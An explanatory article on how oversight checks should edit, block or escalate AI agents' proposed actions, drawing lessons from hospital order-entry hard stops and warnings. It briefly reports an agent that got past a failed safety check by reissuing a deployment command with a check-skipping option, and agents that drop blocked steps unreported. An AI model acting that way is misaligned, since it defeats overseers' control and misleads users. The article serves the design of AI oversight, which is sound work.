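# When an Oversight System Should Edit, Block or Escalate an AI Agent's Proposed Action

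## The three responses, and what hospital orders can teach about them

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as running commands, changing files, sending messages and making payments. Many agents have a check that examines each proposed action before it runs. The check may be a rule, a second model or a person. When something looks wrong, the check can change the action (an edit), refuse it (a block) or hold it until a person decides (an escalation). Asking a person is already common. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 agent systems in production use and found that 15 let users approve or reject individual operations while the agent works.

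Few people have measured how the three responses compare on agents. But for about two decades, hospital ordering software has warned clinicians, refused orders and replaced one order with another, and researchers have recorded the results.

### One proposed action, handled three ways

Programmers keep parallel versions of a project in branches, which can be stored on one programmer's machine, on the team's shared server, or on both. Suppose a user tells an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent lists the branches on the shared server, picks those whose names fit a pattern, and proposes to delete them. This case is slightly adapted from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes a permission system for a coding agent. The request is vague, the deletion is permanent, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

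An edit would replace the command with one that deletes only the local branches, and let that run. Researchers call it trusted editing when a more trusted system rewrites the output of a less trusted one. The edit relies on a guess about what the user wanted. If the guess is wrong, the server stays cluttered and the local branches are gone, possibly along with work that nobody had uploaded.

Neither the agent nor the user can reverse a silent edit, because neither knows about it, whereas a disclosed edit is shown to one of them, who can then restore the original. The technical difference can be as small as one setting. According to Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, a developer can install a hook, a small program that runs before each action and can rewrite it. If the hook returns the rewrite with the setting "allow", the new command normally runs without a prompt,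 and the hook's reason goes only to a debug log. With "ask", the user sees the rewritten command first and can reject it. The hook can also attach a note for the agent to read alongside the result.

A silent edit also raises the question of what the agent's own record should show. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines an operation called Modify, which rewrites the action and returns it to the agent "as if it had been the original". In its example, a call contains a sensitive identifier, and the check replaces the identifier with a stand-in. Because the agent receives the rewritten call, its record at least matches what ran. A cruder edit would leave the original command, which never ran, in the record next to a success message, and the agent would then report that the server is clean.

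Some evidence suggests that such a mismatch does damage. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) tested agents that resumed work from saved states with altered records. A message that a step had succeeded lowered task success by 17 percentage points when the step had not taken effect, and raised it by 10 when it had. Another comparison kept the world the same and added a correct value to a record that contained an error. When the value was written as a truthful note beside the error, recovery was 66%, compared with 51% for a neutral note. When it was written as the agent's own completed action, recovery was 44%, compared with 50% when the record was left alone. The experiments changed records of past steps, not pending actions, so the results apply to silent edits only by analogy, but they favour telling the agent about an edit.

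A block stops the action from running, so there is nothing on the server to undo. A final block ends the attempt, and sometimes the whole task. A returned block gives the agent a reason for the refusal, and the agent tries something else, such as listing the local branches or asking the user which ones to delete. In Claude Code, the agent receives the reason for a refusal, and the user may hear of it only if the agent mentions it. A user who did want those branches deleted can name them explicitly or delete them by hand, so a mistaken block delays the work, and the delay is longer when nobody notices that the work wasn't done.

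An escalation puts the command on hold while someone other than the agent decides. Here the user would see that the branches are on the shared server and could say whether to delete them there, which is the one thing the agent didn't know. Wang and colleagues argue that no model, however capable, can produce context the user never gave, and that seems right for the branches. The person asked always learns of the action beforehand and can stop it or send back a narrower version. If they approve the deletion, though, it is just as permanent. Escalation is also slow. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture* puts typical agent actions at roughly 100 milliseconds to several seconds, while a user who is at lunch may not answer for an hour.

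Deciding whether an action is risky is separate from deciding whether to ask about it or refuse it. *SAFETY SENTRY* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) applies this principle in a guard model that refuses actions that are unacceptable whatever the user wants, and asks about actions that are acceptable in principle but have an unclear purpose or target. Under that scheme, someone should ask the user before the agent deletes the branches. Anthropic's system instead refuses the deletion and leaves the agent to find another way, because it is designed to avoid interrupting users. The agent can still ask the user itself, so the two designs may lead to the same result, but only if the agent does ask.

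### Counting a check's mistakes

A check's false positive rate is the share of harmless actions it flags. Its miss rate, which many papers call the false negative rate, is the share of harmful actions it lets through. Making a check stricter usually lowers the miss rate and raises the false positive rate.

Neither rate describes what it is like to be on the receiving end of the flags. For that one needs the positive predictive value, the share of flagged actions that really are harmful, and it depends heavily on how rare harm is. If $h$ is the share of all actions that are harmful, $m$ the miss rate and $f$ the false positive rate, then

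$$\text{positive predictive value} = \frac{(1-m)\,h}{(1-m)\,h + f\,(1-h)}.$$

A hypothetical check misses 10% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful, the check flags 90 harmful actions and 495 harmless ones, so about 15% of its flags are right. If a safer agent proposes only 10 harmful actions in 10,000, the same check flags 9 of them and about 500 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of its flags are right. A person who has to review the safer agent's flags would find the check close to useless.

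The harm from a false alarm depends on the response. Escalating a valid action takes up someone's attention, blocking it makes the agent redo or abandon the work, and editing it replaces it with an action that may be wrong. Missing a bad action does the same harm whichever response the system would have used, because the action runs as proposed.

A check that can ask questions as well as refuse actions can make further kinds of mistake. Chen and colleagues define an over-ask rate, the share of actions that should simply run but that prompt a question, and an under-ask rate, the share that call for a question but run without one. They tested models on 1,436 recorded steps. The open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 had an over-ask rate of 3.7% because it seldom asked at all, and its under-ask rate was above 57%. The correct answers in that test came from two language models and the team's own review,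 so the figures measure agreement with one view of when a question is due.

### How order entry works

Order entry is the hospital software in which clinicians order drugs, tests and procedures, and it sends each order directly to whoever will fill it. PSNet's *Computerized Provider Order Entry* (2019), a primer from a US government patient-safety site, divides the path of a drug into four steps. A clinician chooses the drug, dose and frequency. Someone in the pharmacy reads the order, a step where bad handwriting used to cause misreadings. A pharmacist checks for allergies and interactions and releases the drug. In a hospital, a nurse usually gives it to the patient. A classic study of hospital patients traced about 90% of medication errors to the first two steps, which order entry replaces or checks.

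Most of the supervision comes from decision support, software that compares each order with the patient's record. It can suggest a usual dose or warn that the patient is allergic to the drug, that two drugs interact, or that a laboratory result makes a drug dangerous, as when a drug harms the kidneys and the patient's kidneys are already failing. *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, a review by the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, reports that the share of non-federal acute-care hospitals in the United States with the certified electronic records the software relies on rose from 59% in 2013 to 97% in 2014. To qualify for federal incentives, hospitals had to switch on the interaction and allergy checks.

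AHRQ found moderate evidence that order-entry software with decision support reduces medication errors, and weaker evidence that it prevents injuries from drugs. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies of alerts that appear while a clinician is prescribing, and 58 reported better prescribing. Prevented injuries are much harder to count than changed prescriptions, and only about one in seven studies looked at what happened to patients. Most also fell short of the review's quality criteria.

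Alerts differ in how much response they require. A passive alert appears on the screen and needs no answer. A soft stop interrupts, but the user usually needs only to acknowledge it to proceed, according to Feldman, Buchalter and Hayes (2018) in *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*. Some soft stops require a little more. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes one for high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease, which offers a ready-made order. A clinician who overrides it must choose a reason from a list, such as "will discuss with patient". The override rate is the share of warnings after which the original order still goes ahead. It is easy to measure because the software logs every click, but it doesn't measure false alarms, because clinicians also dismiss correct warnings, especially when they have alert fatigue from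 seeing too many unimportant ones.

A hard stop prevents the clinician from going on. Some hard stops are absolute, and others can be overridden after a serious extra step, such as a call to a pharmacist or a specialist. Papers use the term inconsistently. Lewkowicz, Wohlbrandt and Boettinger (2020), in *Economic impact of clinical decision support interventions based on electronic health records*, found it used both for an alert that physicians must click before moving on and for a real refusal that requires them to call the laboratory director. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* uses it for any prompt that a prescriber must answer. A prompt that one click will clear is a soft stop, whatever its label, and counting it as a hard stop would make refusals look weaker than they are.

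### From hospital orders to agent actions

| In the hospital | What happens to the order | Counterpart for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Soft stop | It goes ahead if the clinician still wants it after the warning | A warning returned to the agent, which can repeat the action |
| Hard stop with no release | It does not go ahead | A final block |
| Hard stop that a pharmacist can lift | It goes ahead only if the pharmacist agrees | A block joined to an escalation |
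| Automatic substitution | A different order goes ahead | An edit, silent or disclosed |

A soft stop is none of the three responses. Like a returned block, it sends the decision back to whoever made the proposal, but it leaves the agent free to go ahead with the original action. *StateMirror* (2026) tests something close to a soft stop for coding agents. Before a call runs, the system warns that it relies on something the model has made up. In one trial, the system examined 3,829 actions and issued 50 warnings, and 46 of the flagged calls then failed at once, a positive predictive value of at least 92%. In 79 cases where the warnings did reach the agent, it spent 15.8% less time and took 6.0% fewer steps, and it solved 48 of the tasks with or without them. The flagged calls were mostly ones that would have failed harmlessly anyway, so the results don't show how an agent would treat a warning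 about a command that would have worked and done damage.

A hard stop that a pharmacist can lift combines blocking with escalation. The software first refuses the order, and the escalation begins only if the clinician cares enough to call, which filters out some requests. An agent can ask for a second opinion with almost no effort, so the same rule applied to an agent could send every refused action to a person.

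Hospitals also influence orders before anyone places them, by filling in a default dose or taking a test off the menu. Lewkowicz and colleagues class removing a test as restriction of choice. For an AI agent, the closest equivalent is the set of tools it has. Neither hospital measure is a response to a proposed action, though the results can look similar from outside.

### Where the comparison is weak

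Clinicians have years of training, answer for their orders, and know the patient. A physician who overrides an interaction warning may know that the patient has taken the two drugs together for years without trouble. AHRQ found that whether overrides were appropriate depended largely on the type of alert, so a good share of them can be sound judgment. An agent that proceeds after a warning deserves less trust, because its understanding of the situation is often what is in doubt. Anthropic describes agents that mistake a shared resource for a test copy, or someone else's branch for their own. A warning helps such an agent if it supplies the missing fact, such as that the branches belong to other people, but probably does little if it only advises caution.

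Clinicians look for ways around a block, and PSNet notes that many of their workarounds are reasonable adaptations to badly designed software. An agent can also look for a way around, and it can try again within seconds, which makes a block less reliable. In one of Anthropic's examples, a deployment command failed a safety check, and the agent reissued it with an option that skipped the check. Each new attempt is another chance for the oversight system to miss an action it should stop. If five attempts each had an independent 10% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one did would be 41%. Real attempts resemble one another, so that figure is only a rough guide, but a miss rate measured on single actions will understate the risk from an agent that keeps trying.

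A pharmacist and a nurse still review a bad order that the software misses, but a shell command that gets past a check runs without further review. Hospital checks also deal mostly with honest mistakes, whereas an agent may be following instructions that an attacker planted in a web page.

The hospital evidence is most useful where a person has the same role in both settings. Studies of clinicians who click through warnings are useful evidence about how users might respond when escalations interrupt them dozens of times a day, but they offer little evidence about how a language model reads a warning.

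## A hard stop on a dangerous drug combination: the Philadelphia trial

In August 2006, two University of Pennsylvania hospitals began blocking orders that would put a patient on a dangerous pair of drugs. The block applied to a random half of the clinicians, and a pharmacist could lift it. In *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert*, Strom, Schinnar and Aberra (2010) found that these clinicians dropped far more of the orders than those working under the hospitals' usual practice. But the university's ethics board stopped the trial because four patients had gone without a drug they needed.

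### Why the drugs clash, and why some patients need both

Warfarin thins the blood of people who are prone to dangerous clots. Too little lets clots form, and too much causes bleeding. Trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole is a common antibiotic, often sold as Bactrim. Its sulfamethoxazole competes for the enzyme that clears the most potent form of warfarin, according to EBM Consult's *The Mechanism for Trimethoprim/Sulfamethoxazole's (Bactrim; Bactrim DS; Septra) Inhibition of Warfarin*. The warfarin then stays in the body longer, and bleeding can become more likely in as little as three days. Brian Strom, who led the trial, told Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's health system, that this is one of the very few drug interactions that have proved to matter.

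Even so, some 300 patients a year were still receiving both drugs when the trial came out, and some of them should have been. The antibiotic prevents and treats Pneumocystis pneumonia, a lung infection that can kill people with HIV or otherwise weakened immune systems. The medical blog post *The CPOE patient safety dogma is gradually coming apart at the seams* (2010) points out that nothing absolutely rules out the combination as long as staff test the patient's clotting often, which is easy in a hospital. The ordering software's rule depended only on the two drugs, so it also applied to patients who should have received both.

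### The block and the phone call

Strom's team enrolled 1,981 clinicians and analysed the orders of 1,971. Nearly all were resident physicians (doctors in training), and the rest were nurse practitioners. Half went into the hard-stop group. In the other half, the control group, a pharmacist continued to phone clinicians about the bleeding risk when they prescribed both drugs. The researchers counted the control group's orders that would have triggered the block.

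The trial compared a hard stop with a phone call. HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm than Good?* wrongly described the control as a pop-up that clinicians could easily override, which would have made it a soft stop.

In the hard-stop group, the block appeared when a clinician ordered the antibiotic for a patient on warfarin, warfarin for a patient on the antibiotic, or both at once. Strom and Schinnar (2011), in *Evaluating Health Information Technology’s Clinical Effects*, reproduce the message, which described the combination as "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic. In those cases, clinicians had to contact the inpatient pharmacy for instructions on how to get the order through. Clinicians could also proceed without speaking to anyone if they entered the prevention of Pneumocystis pneumonia as the reason for the antibiotic. They used this exception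 for only seven alerts.

The message was less helpful to clinicians ordering warfarin. It told them to stop the antibiotic, after which the software would process the warfarin, and it mentioned no exception for patients who needed both. Yet warfarin made up 77% of the 8,826 prescriptions that clinicians in the trial wrote for either drug, according to the counts in HealthExec's *AIM Feature*.

### How often clinicians gave up the order

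The researchers counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the same drug within 10 minutes, which they considered a reasonable time to react.

| | Hard stop | Pharmacist's phone call |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians who triggered an alert, or would have | 55 | 45 |
| Patients involved | 52 | 44 |
| Alerts, real or counterfactual | 194 | 148 |
| Order not repeated within 10 minutes | 111 (57.2%) | 20 (13.5%) |
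| Order repeated within 10 minutes | 83 (42.8%) | 128 (86.5%) |

Strom and colleagues summarised the difference as an odds ratio of 0.12, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.045 to 0.33. The odds of an event are the number of times it happened divided by the number of times it did not. Here the event is a repeated order, and the odds ratio divides the odds in the hard-stop group by the odds in the control group:

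$$\frac{83/111}{128/20} \approx \frac{0.75}{6.4} \approx 0.12.$$

The published ratio also adjusts for the type of clinician and for some clinicians triggering several alerts, but the adjustment makes little difference here. Strom and Schinnar write that clinicians were 88% less likely to reorder the drug, which overstates the result. The share of orders that clinicians repeated fell by about half, from 86.5% to 42.8%. When an event is common, an odds ratio always looks more dramatic than the change in shares.

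Halving the repeats is still a large effect, but the measure has problems that could skew the result in either direction. The 10-minute window favours the block, because a pop-up appears at once and a pharmacist may take longer than that to call. On the other hand, HealthExec reports that 78 of the 83 repeated orders in the hard-stop group were for warfarin. On this measure, a clinician who obeyed the message, stopped the antibiotic and re-entered the warfarin would be hard to distinguish from one who was simply trying again.

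The effect also faded after the first three months, as clinicians gave the desired response less and less often, although the two groups still differed at the end. Strom and Schinnar suggest that the alerts may have begun to lose their effect. Or clinicians may have learned how to get an exception, which would be less worrying.

The trial did not count bleeding events. Strom and Schinnar acknowledge that it is unclear whether the block did more good than harm, and that finding out would require checking the records of patients who received both drugs to see how the interaction affected them.

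### Four delayed treatments

The ethics board had at first objected to the trial because its members were so convinced the block would work that they questioned whether it was ethical to withhold it from the control group. They eventually approved the study on condition that the researchers check every month for unintended consequences.

Those checks found four patients in the hard-stop group. One got the antibiotic three days late, although infectious disease specialists had recommended it. Another, who was critically ill, never got the antibiotic meant to protect them from infection. The other two got their warfarin one day and three days late. The board ended the trial on 13 February 2007, about three weeks early.

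None of the four patients seems to have been harmed. The researchers reviewed their medical records and found no infection or clotting event that the delays could have caused. Strom nevertheless told the Wall Street Journal's health blog that the block "actually hurt people", a remark repeated in Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?*. His claim goes further than the records, which show only that the delays exposed the four patients to a risk they should not have faced.

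David Bates of Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, who wrote the commentary that accompanied the trial, was especially concerned about the missing antibiotic because it is the best drug for some serious infections. He judged that these patients were in more danger from not getting it promptly than from the interaction, as International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reported. If Bates was right, the block made those two patients less safe overall, even if it eliminated their risk of bleeding from the combination.

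Four delays in 194 hard stops is about 2%. But the stops involved only 52 patients, some of whom had several, so 4 in 52, or nearly 8%, is a better guide to the risk for a patient whose order the software blocked. Four cases are so few that, by the usual calculation, they are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 2% and 19% of patients.

The count alone can't show that the block caused the delays. Suppose none of the 44 control patients had a delay. If four delays were distributed at random among all 96 patients, they would all fall in the hard-stop group about 8% of the time, which is too often to rule out chance. The individual cases are better evidence, because the researchers looked specifically for delays that were likely or definitely related to the block. But this method is biased toward finding harms, because a reviewer can find a missing antibiotic in a patient's chart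 but not a bleed that the block prevented. Only a comparison of bleeding in the two groups could have revealed that benefit, and with about 50 patients in each group, the difference would have had to be very large to be detected.

The four cases showed that the exception route could fail, which was reason enough for a board responsible for those patients to act. But there were too few cases to estimate how often it would fail, or to tell whether the hospitals were better off going back to phone calls.

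### A warning that demanded an answer

A gentler measure might have avoided the delays, and the same team tested one at the same hospitals over an overlapping period. Anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen also make bleeding more likely in patients on warfarin. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010), in *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, randomly assigned 1,963 clinicians to one of two warnings about this combination. The control group got the passive alert that came with the commercial software. The other group got a customized alert that required a response. Prescribers had to pause and enter a specific reason for overriding it, according to the trial's registration as listed by Veeva, a company that publishes a clinical trial database. They could then proceed without anyone else's approval.

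The customized alert made no detectable difference compared with the passive one. Clinicians gave up the order after 25% of the customized alerts (114 of 464) and 28% of the passive ones (154 of 560). The adjusted odds ratio for going ahead with the order was 1.22, which nominally favours the passive alert, but the confidence interval runs from 0.69 to 2.16, so the customized alert could have reduced these orders somewhat or increased them considerably. An effect close to the hard stop's odds ratio of 0.12 is very unlikely.

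The two trials don't directly compare a hard stop with a soft stop, since they involved different drugs and control groups, but the contrast is suggestive. In one trial, most exceptions required a conversation with a pharmacist. In the other, a clinician could get past the alert by typing a reason, which takes a few seconds and doesn't require anyone's agreement. The result also seems to conflict with a principle that Bell and colleagues repeat in their 2025 review, that interruptive alerts are likely to work better than passive ones. Whether that holds may depend on what the interruption requires the clinician to do.

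### What 32 studies of hard stops found

In 2018 Powers and colleagues at Yale published a systematic review of 32 studies of hard stops in electronic health records. Health outcomes improved in 79% of the studies that measured them, and process outcomes, such as whether clinicians ordered what a guideline recommends, improved in 88%. TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care*, which quotes the review, swaps the two percentages. It also gives a more detailed and less favorable breakdown, in which 11 of 15 studies of how care was delivered showed an improvement, but only half of those that focused on patients' health did. The two sets of figures are hard to reconcile, and both count small and large improvements equally. Most of the hard stops in the review seem to have changed what clinicians did, but the evidence that they improved patients' health is weaker.

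Four of the studies compared hard stops directly with soft stops, and hard stops did better in three. In the fourth, which tested reminders to renew orders for restraining patients, both kinds did better than no alert, and neither did better than the other. No study compared how often patients were harmed under each kind, which would be the most useful comparison.

Scoring warnings by compliance also unfairly favors hard stops. According to one presentation slide, *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, clinicians accepted 100% of the most serious drug-interaction warnings where they were hard stops and 34% where they were not. But clinicians can't refuse a hard stop, so the acceptance rate would be 100% even if the rule were wrong every time.

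Powers and colleagues found unintended consequences in 11 studies. Some clinicians avoided the stops by no longer using the features that triggered them. At one hospital, staff had to record the purpose of chemotherapy before they could complete a note, so they avoided the note template, and the records were no more complete than before. In another study, the researchers suspected that users were entering false values to stay below the threshold for a stop. When a pain assessment was compulsory, many providers clicked through it as fast as they could, even when that left contradictory information in the record.

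Several of these were required fields that users could fill in by themselves, so they were hard stops only in a looser sense. The pain assessment in particular is more like the customized warfarin alert than the Philadelphia block, so we can learn little from its failure about what happens when someone else has to agree.

Users accepted hard stops more readily where hospitals had involved them in the design, revised it several times and responded quickly to complaints. One study attributed its stop's good reception to how rarely it appeared. ISMP's *A hard look at hard stops and workarounds* (2023), a bulletin from a US medication-safety institute, also recommends that hospitals reduce workarounds by including physicians and pharmacists in decisions about hard stops.

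### The argument from rare valid exceptions

Blocking a bad order takes a little of the clinician's time. Nearly all the other harm from a hard stop falls on the few patients for whom the blocked order was right, so a hard stop can have an excellent average record and still be dangerous. This is hard to see from the 2% figure, which divides the delays by all the stops, including the many that did no damage. It would be more relevant to know how many of the patients who needed both drugs had to wait, but we can't tell from the trial. If, say, 10 of the 52 patients were valid exceptions, then 4 of those 10 had to wait.

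Strom's explanation for the delays was that prescribers probably got distracted partway through and never called the pharmacy. The speed of an exception route therefore depends on how often people forget to call, as well as on how long the call takes. For example, if the call takes 10 minutes and nine clinicians in ten make it, but the tenth forgets and someone notices three days later, the average delay is more than seven hours, almost all of it due to the forgotten order. Halving the length of the call would cut that average by less than five minutes. If the software reminded the clinician after an hour, and the clinician then got the order through at once, the average would fall to about 15 minutes.

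Strom proposed making the stop easier to override for patients with HIV and other conditions that urgently require both drugs, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Unintended consequences of Health IT*. The Pneumocystis shortcut already did some of this, but it covered only the antibiotic, and only for prevention. Strom also thought that hospitals should keep hard stops for cases with no alternative, such as an order of isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects, for a pregnant patient. Hardly any pregnant patient needs isotretinoin urgently, so a slow exception route would harm almost nobody. The drugs in the trial were a worse candidate for a hard stop, despite their dangerous interaction, because some patients urgently needed both.

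The clinician had to make the call, but the patient would suffer if nobody made it. Similarly, when an AI agent drops a blocked step without telling the user, the user bears the consequences. Letting an agent bypass a block by typing a reason is no safer than letting a clinician do so, because the agent can produce a plausible reason as easily as it produced the action.

One remedy is for the system to request the exception automatically, so that a valid order isn't lost because someone forgot about it. In Philadelphia, the pharmacists would have received 194 blocked orders, including 111 that clinicians did not try again within 10 minutes. Most of those were probably unnecessary, but they may well have included at least some of the four delayed treatments, and the pharmacists could not have used the software to identify them.

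## Blocking unnecessary laboratory tests

In January 2011, the Cleveland Clinic in Ohio began blocking orders for laboratory tests that a patient had already had that day. As in the Philadelphia trial, clinicians could get past the block by phoning. Those who didn't call usually lost very little, because the refusal came with the earlier result if it was available.

The hospital had first tried a warning that clinicians could dismiss. *Strategies for Appropriate Test Utilization* (Procop, 2014) reports that specialists with a narrow group of patients tended to heed it, but most clinicians ignored it when it appeared to everyone for a common test. Gary Procop, the pathologist who led the project, then introduced the block for a dozen tests that a committee thought nobody needed twice in one day. The medical staff reviewed the list before it took effect. The list eventually grew to more than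 1,200 tests, but the committee left out any that clinicians disputed, and an IT specialist could quickly remove a test that caused problems. The block rarely stopped a valid order, partly because the committee had picked tests for which valid repeats were rare.

*Duplicate laboratory test reduction using a clinical decision support tool* (Procop, Yerian and colleagues, 2014) reports that blocking 11,790 orders over two years saved $183,586, or about $16 per order. The team looked for harm to patients and found no reports of any. If the search would have caught every case, finding none in 11,790 blocked orders would put the true rate of harm below about 1 in 3,900, with 95% confidence. But the search probably would not have caught every case, because people rarely file reports about tests that were not run.

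The block also did much better than a warning that clinicians could dismiss without giving a reason. It prevented 92.3% of duplicate tests, compared with 42.6% for the warning (Procop, Keating and colleagues, *Reducing duplicate testing*, 2015). However, the block ran at Cleveland Clinic's main hospital and the warning at its regional hospitals. Half the regional practitioners were in private practice, and many of them might still handwrite orders and give them to a clerk, according to Today's Hospitalist's *Shutting down orders for duplicate tests* (2014). Warning a clerk is unlikely to achieve much, so part of the gap may come from who saw the message.

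The gap has since widened. Cleveland Clinic's *Laboratory Stewardship Committee 2024 Annual Report* (2025) shows that the block fired 14,952 times in 2024 and that only 107 tests (0.7%) then went ahead. The warnings stopped about 15% of duplicates, and clinicians were dismissing a growing share of the warnings. Those warnings prevented 20,086 tests, which implies that there were roughly 134,000 of them that year, compared with 14,020 in 2013. Alert fatigue is a plausible explanation for the rise in dismissals, although the mix of tests may have changed too.

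The block saved less than $7 for each test it prevented in 2024. A doctor's phone call could easily cost more than that, so the block saves money only because doctors rarely call.

### What counts as a prevented test

These percentages are shares of alerts, and one clinician can trigger several. Physician's Weekly reports that Procop's team noticed many doctors repeatedly trying to get past the block before they realized they couldn't. If a doctor triggers the block three times and then gets the test by phoning for an exception, the log will contain three alerts and one test, as if the block had prevented two tests.

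Counting by patient instead of by alert can give a very different result. Rader, Philip and colleagues (2026) describe a hard stop at UMass Memorial Medical Center on tests for Clostridioides difficile, a gut bacterium that can cause severe diarrhea. It fired 432 times, and staff ran 79 tests, or 18% of the number of alerts. But the alerts concerned only 214 patients, so if each test was for a different patient, 37% of the patients were tested.

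Counting each alert separately can also make warnings look more effective than they are. *A mixed-methods study assessing the performance of a clinical decision support tool* (Peaper, Rathod and colleagues, 2025) examined a warning at Yale New Haven Hospital that appeared when clinicians ordered a C. difficile test for a patient who had recently taken laxatives. Clinicians accepted 42.3% of the warnings, but often they then reordered the test and overrode the next warning within a minute. When the researchers grouped the alerts into five-minute episodes, the acceptance rate was 25.4%.

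A more serious problem is that clinicians drop some orders without any prompting. Sarkisian, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Point of care randomization (POCR) engine*, measured how many in a UCLA trial of repeat orders for HbA1c. This test measures average blood sugar over roughly three months and rarely needs repeating within 30 days. When a clinician started a repeat order, the software randomly assigned the patient to a dismissible warning or no warning. Without the warning, clinicians signed 104 orders for 161 patients (65%), so they dropped about a third of the orders unprompted. With the warning, they signed 18 orders for 172 patients (10%).

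If about a third of Cleveland's duplicate orders would also have lapsed without intervention, 65% would have gone ahead. The regional warning let 57% through, only 12% fewer than that baseline, while the block let 8% through, 88% fewer. These numbers are rough because the tests and hospitals were different, but they suggest that the warning had even less effect than the original comparison implied.

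The UCLA warning, by contrast, cut signed orders by 84%, so a dismissible warning can be nearly as effective as a block. It showed the date and result of the earlier test and removed the new order unless the clinician chose to keep it. Yale's warning also removed the order by default, yet clinicians went ahead in three-quarters of episodes, most likely because they had reasons the warning didn't address. When the researchers phoned 100 of them, 48 mentioned increased stool output, 34 mentioned antibiotics, which make the infection more likely, and 28 said a senior doctor had told them to order the test. A UCLA clinician who learned that a result was already available had little reason to keep the order. The UCLA effect may not last, however, since the trial ran for only three months and Cleveland's warnings lost much of their effect over a decade.

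### 414 requests and no refusals

In the first two years of Cleveland's block, clinicians asked for 414 exceptions, about one for every 28 blocked orders, and the laboratory granted them all. The reviewers may have approved every request regardless of its merits, or phoning may have been enough trouble that only clinicians with good reasons did it.

Both could be true, and judging by the procedure, the reviewers very likely weren't filtering anything. Doctors had to call the laboratory's client services department, which recorded their name and reason and gave them a code that changed daily. Procop wanted doctors to be able to get the test whenever they were convinced a patient needed it, so any filtering must have happened before the call. He expected this, telling Today's Hospitalist that if doctors had to take a few extra steps, "many will live without the duplicate".

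A similar system reduced C. difficile testing at three other hospitals. *Prescriber Behavior in Clostridioides difficile Testing* (Mizusawa, Small and colleagues, 2019) reported that weekly tests per 1,000 inpatient days fell by 25%, 37% and 31%. Clinicians at these hospitals who overrode a warning needed approval from the laboratory, which granted every request, according to *Role of diagnostic stewardship in reducing healthcare-facility–onset Clostridioides difficile infections* (Shallal, Cherabuddi and colleagues, 2023). The warning probably accounts for some of the decline, none of which came from the laboratory refusing a request.

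It is still unclear whether the people who called had good reasons. At the University of North Carolina's medical center, the reviewers were physicians who oversee antibiotic use, and they could refuse. Doughman, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of a hard stop for C. difficile testing*, found that the reviewers turned down 20 of 53 requests. None of those 20 patients later received treatment for the infection, and the only one who needed a test during the same stay tested negative. The refusals seem to have been sound, so having to ask had not screened out these weak requests. It had also led clinicians to bypass the reviewers in another 32 cases, with approval from someone else or no approval at all.

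At Newport Hospital in Rhode Island, reviewers approved 65 of 72 test requests (90%). McCormick, Jackson and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of mandatory nucleic acid amplification test (NAAT) testing approval*, interpret the high approval rate as a sign that clinicians were thinking harder before ordering tests. The refusals came early, which fits that interpretation. But the approval rate would look the same if the reviewers had become more lenient, and a 129-bed hospital produces too few requests to distinguish between the two explanations.

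To learn more from Cleveland's call records, independent doctors could grade the 414 reasons alongside reasons collected from clinicians who gave up. If the two sets were equally good, the phone call would have selected for clinicians' persistence rather than patients' need. Researchers could also compare how often repeat tests changed treatment before and after the block. The most direct experiment would randomly assign clinicians to see the code on the screen, call a clerk, or call a specialist who could refuse. Comparing the first two groups would isolate the effect of the call, and comparing the last two would isolate the effect of the review.

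Reasons for exceptions can also reveal mistakes in the rule. Riley, Stanley and colleagues (2020), in *An Electronic Strategy for Eliminating Unnecessary Duplicate Genetic Testing*, studied a block on repeats of genetic tests whose results don't change over a lifetime. Most calls asking to lift the block were justified, because the original programming lacked codes for cases it should have exempted. A better rule would have made those calls unnecessary.

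A phone call takes a clinician the same few minutes whether or not the patient needs the test, so requiring one filters out unnecessary tests only to the extent that clinicians want necessary tests more. AI agents can request exceptions with very little effort, but limiting the number of exceptions per task might have some of the same effect.

### Comparing blocks and warnings for C. difficile

Wrongly blocking a C. difficile test can do more harm than wrongly blocking a repeat blood test, because it may delay treatment of a serious infection. But unnecessary tests also do harm. Many hospital patients carry the bacterium without being ill, and the most sensitive tests can't distinguish carriers from infected patients. If a carrier has diarrhea from laxatives and tests positive, a doctor may prescribe unneeded antibiotics.

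*Computerized clinical decision support may help reduce unnecessary C. diff testing* (American College of Physicians, 2022) summarizes the largest comparison, which covered 15 American hospitals over two years. The software intervened when a clinician ordered a duplicate test or when the patient had recently received laxatives. Clinicians needed someone's approval, such as another clinician's signature, to pass a hard stop. Two hospitals relied on staff instead of software.

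| | Hospitals | Orders per 1,000 patient-days, before | After | Unadjusted fall | Adjusted fall (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard stop | 9 | 13.1 | 9.9 | 24% | 33% (30% to 36%) |
| Soft stop | 4 | 10.5 | 7.6 | 28% | 23% (21% to 25%) |
| Human review | 2 | 12.6 | 9.9 | 21% | 21% (15% to 28%) |

Soft stops do slightly better in the unadjusted figures. Hard stops do better only after the researchers adjust for each hospital's testing strategy and for the number of infections that a national model predicted there. The adjustment may well be right, since hospitals treat different patients and use different tests. But only four hospitals used soft stops, so one unusual hospital could affect the comparison considerably.

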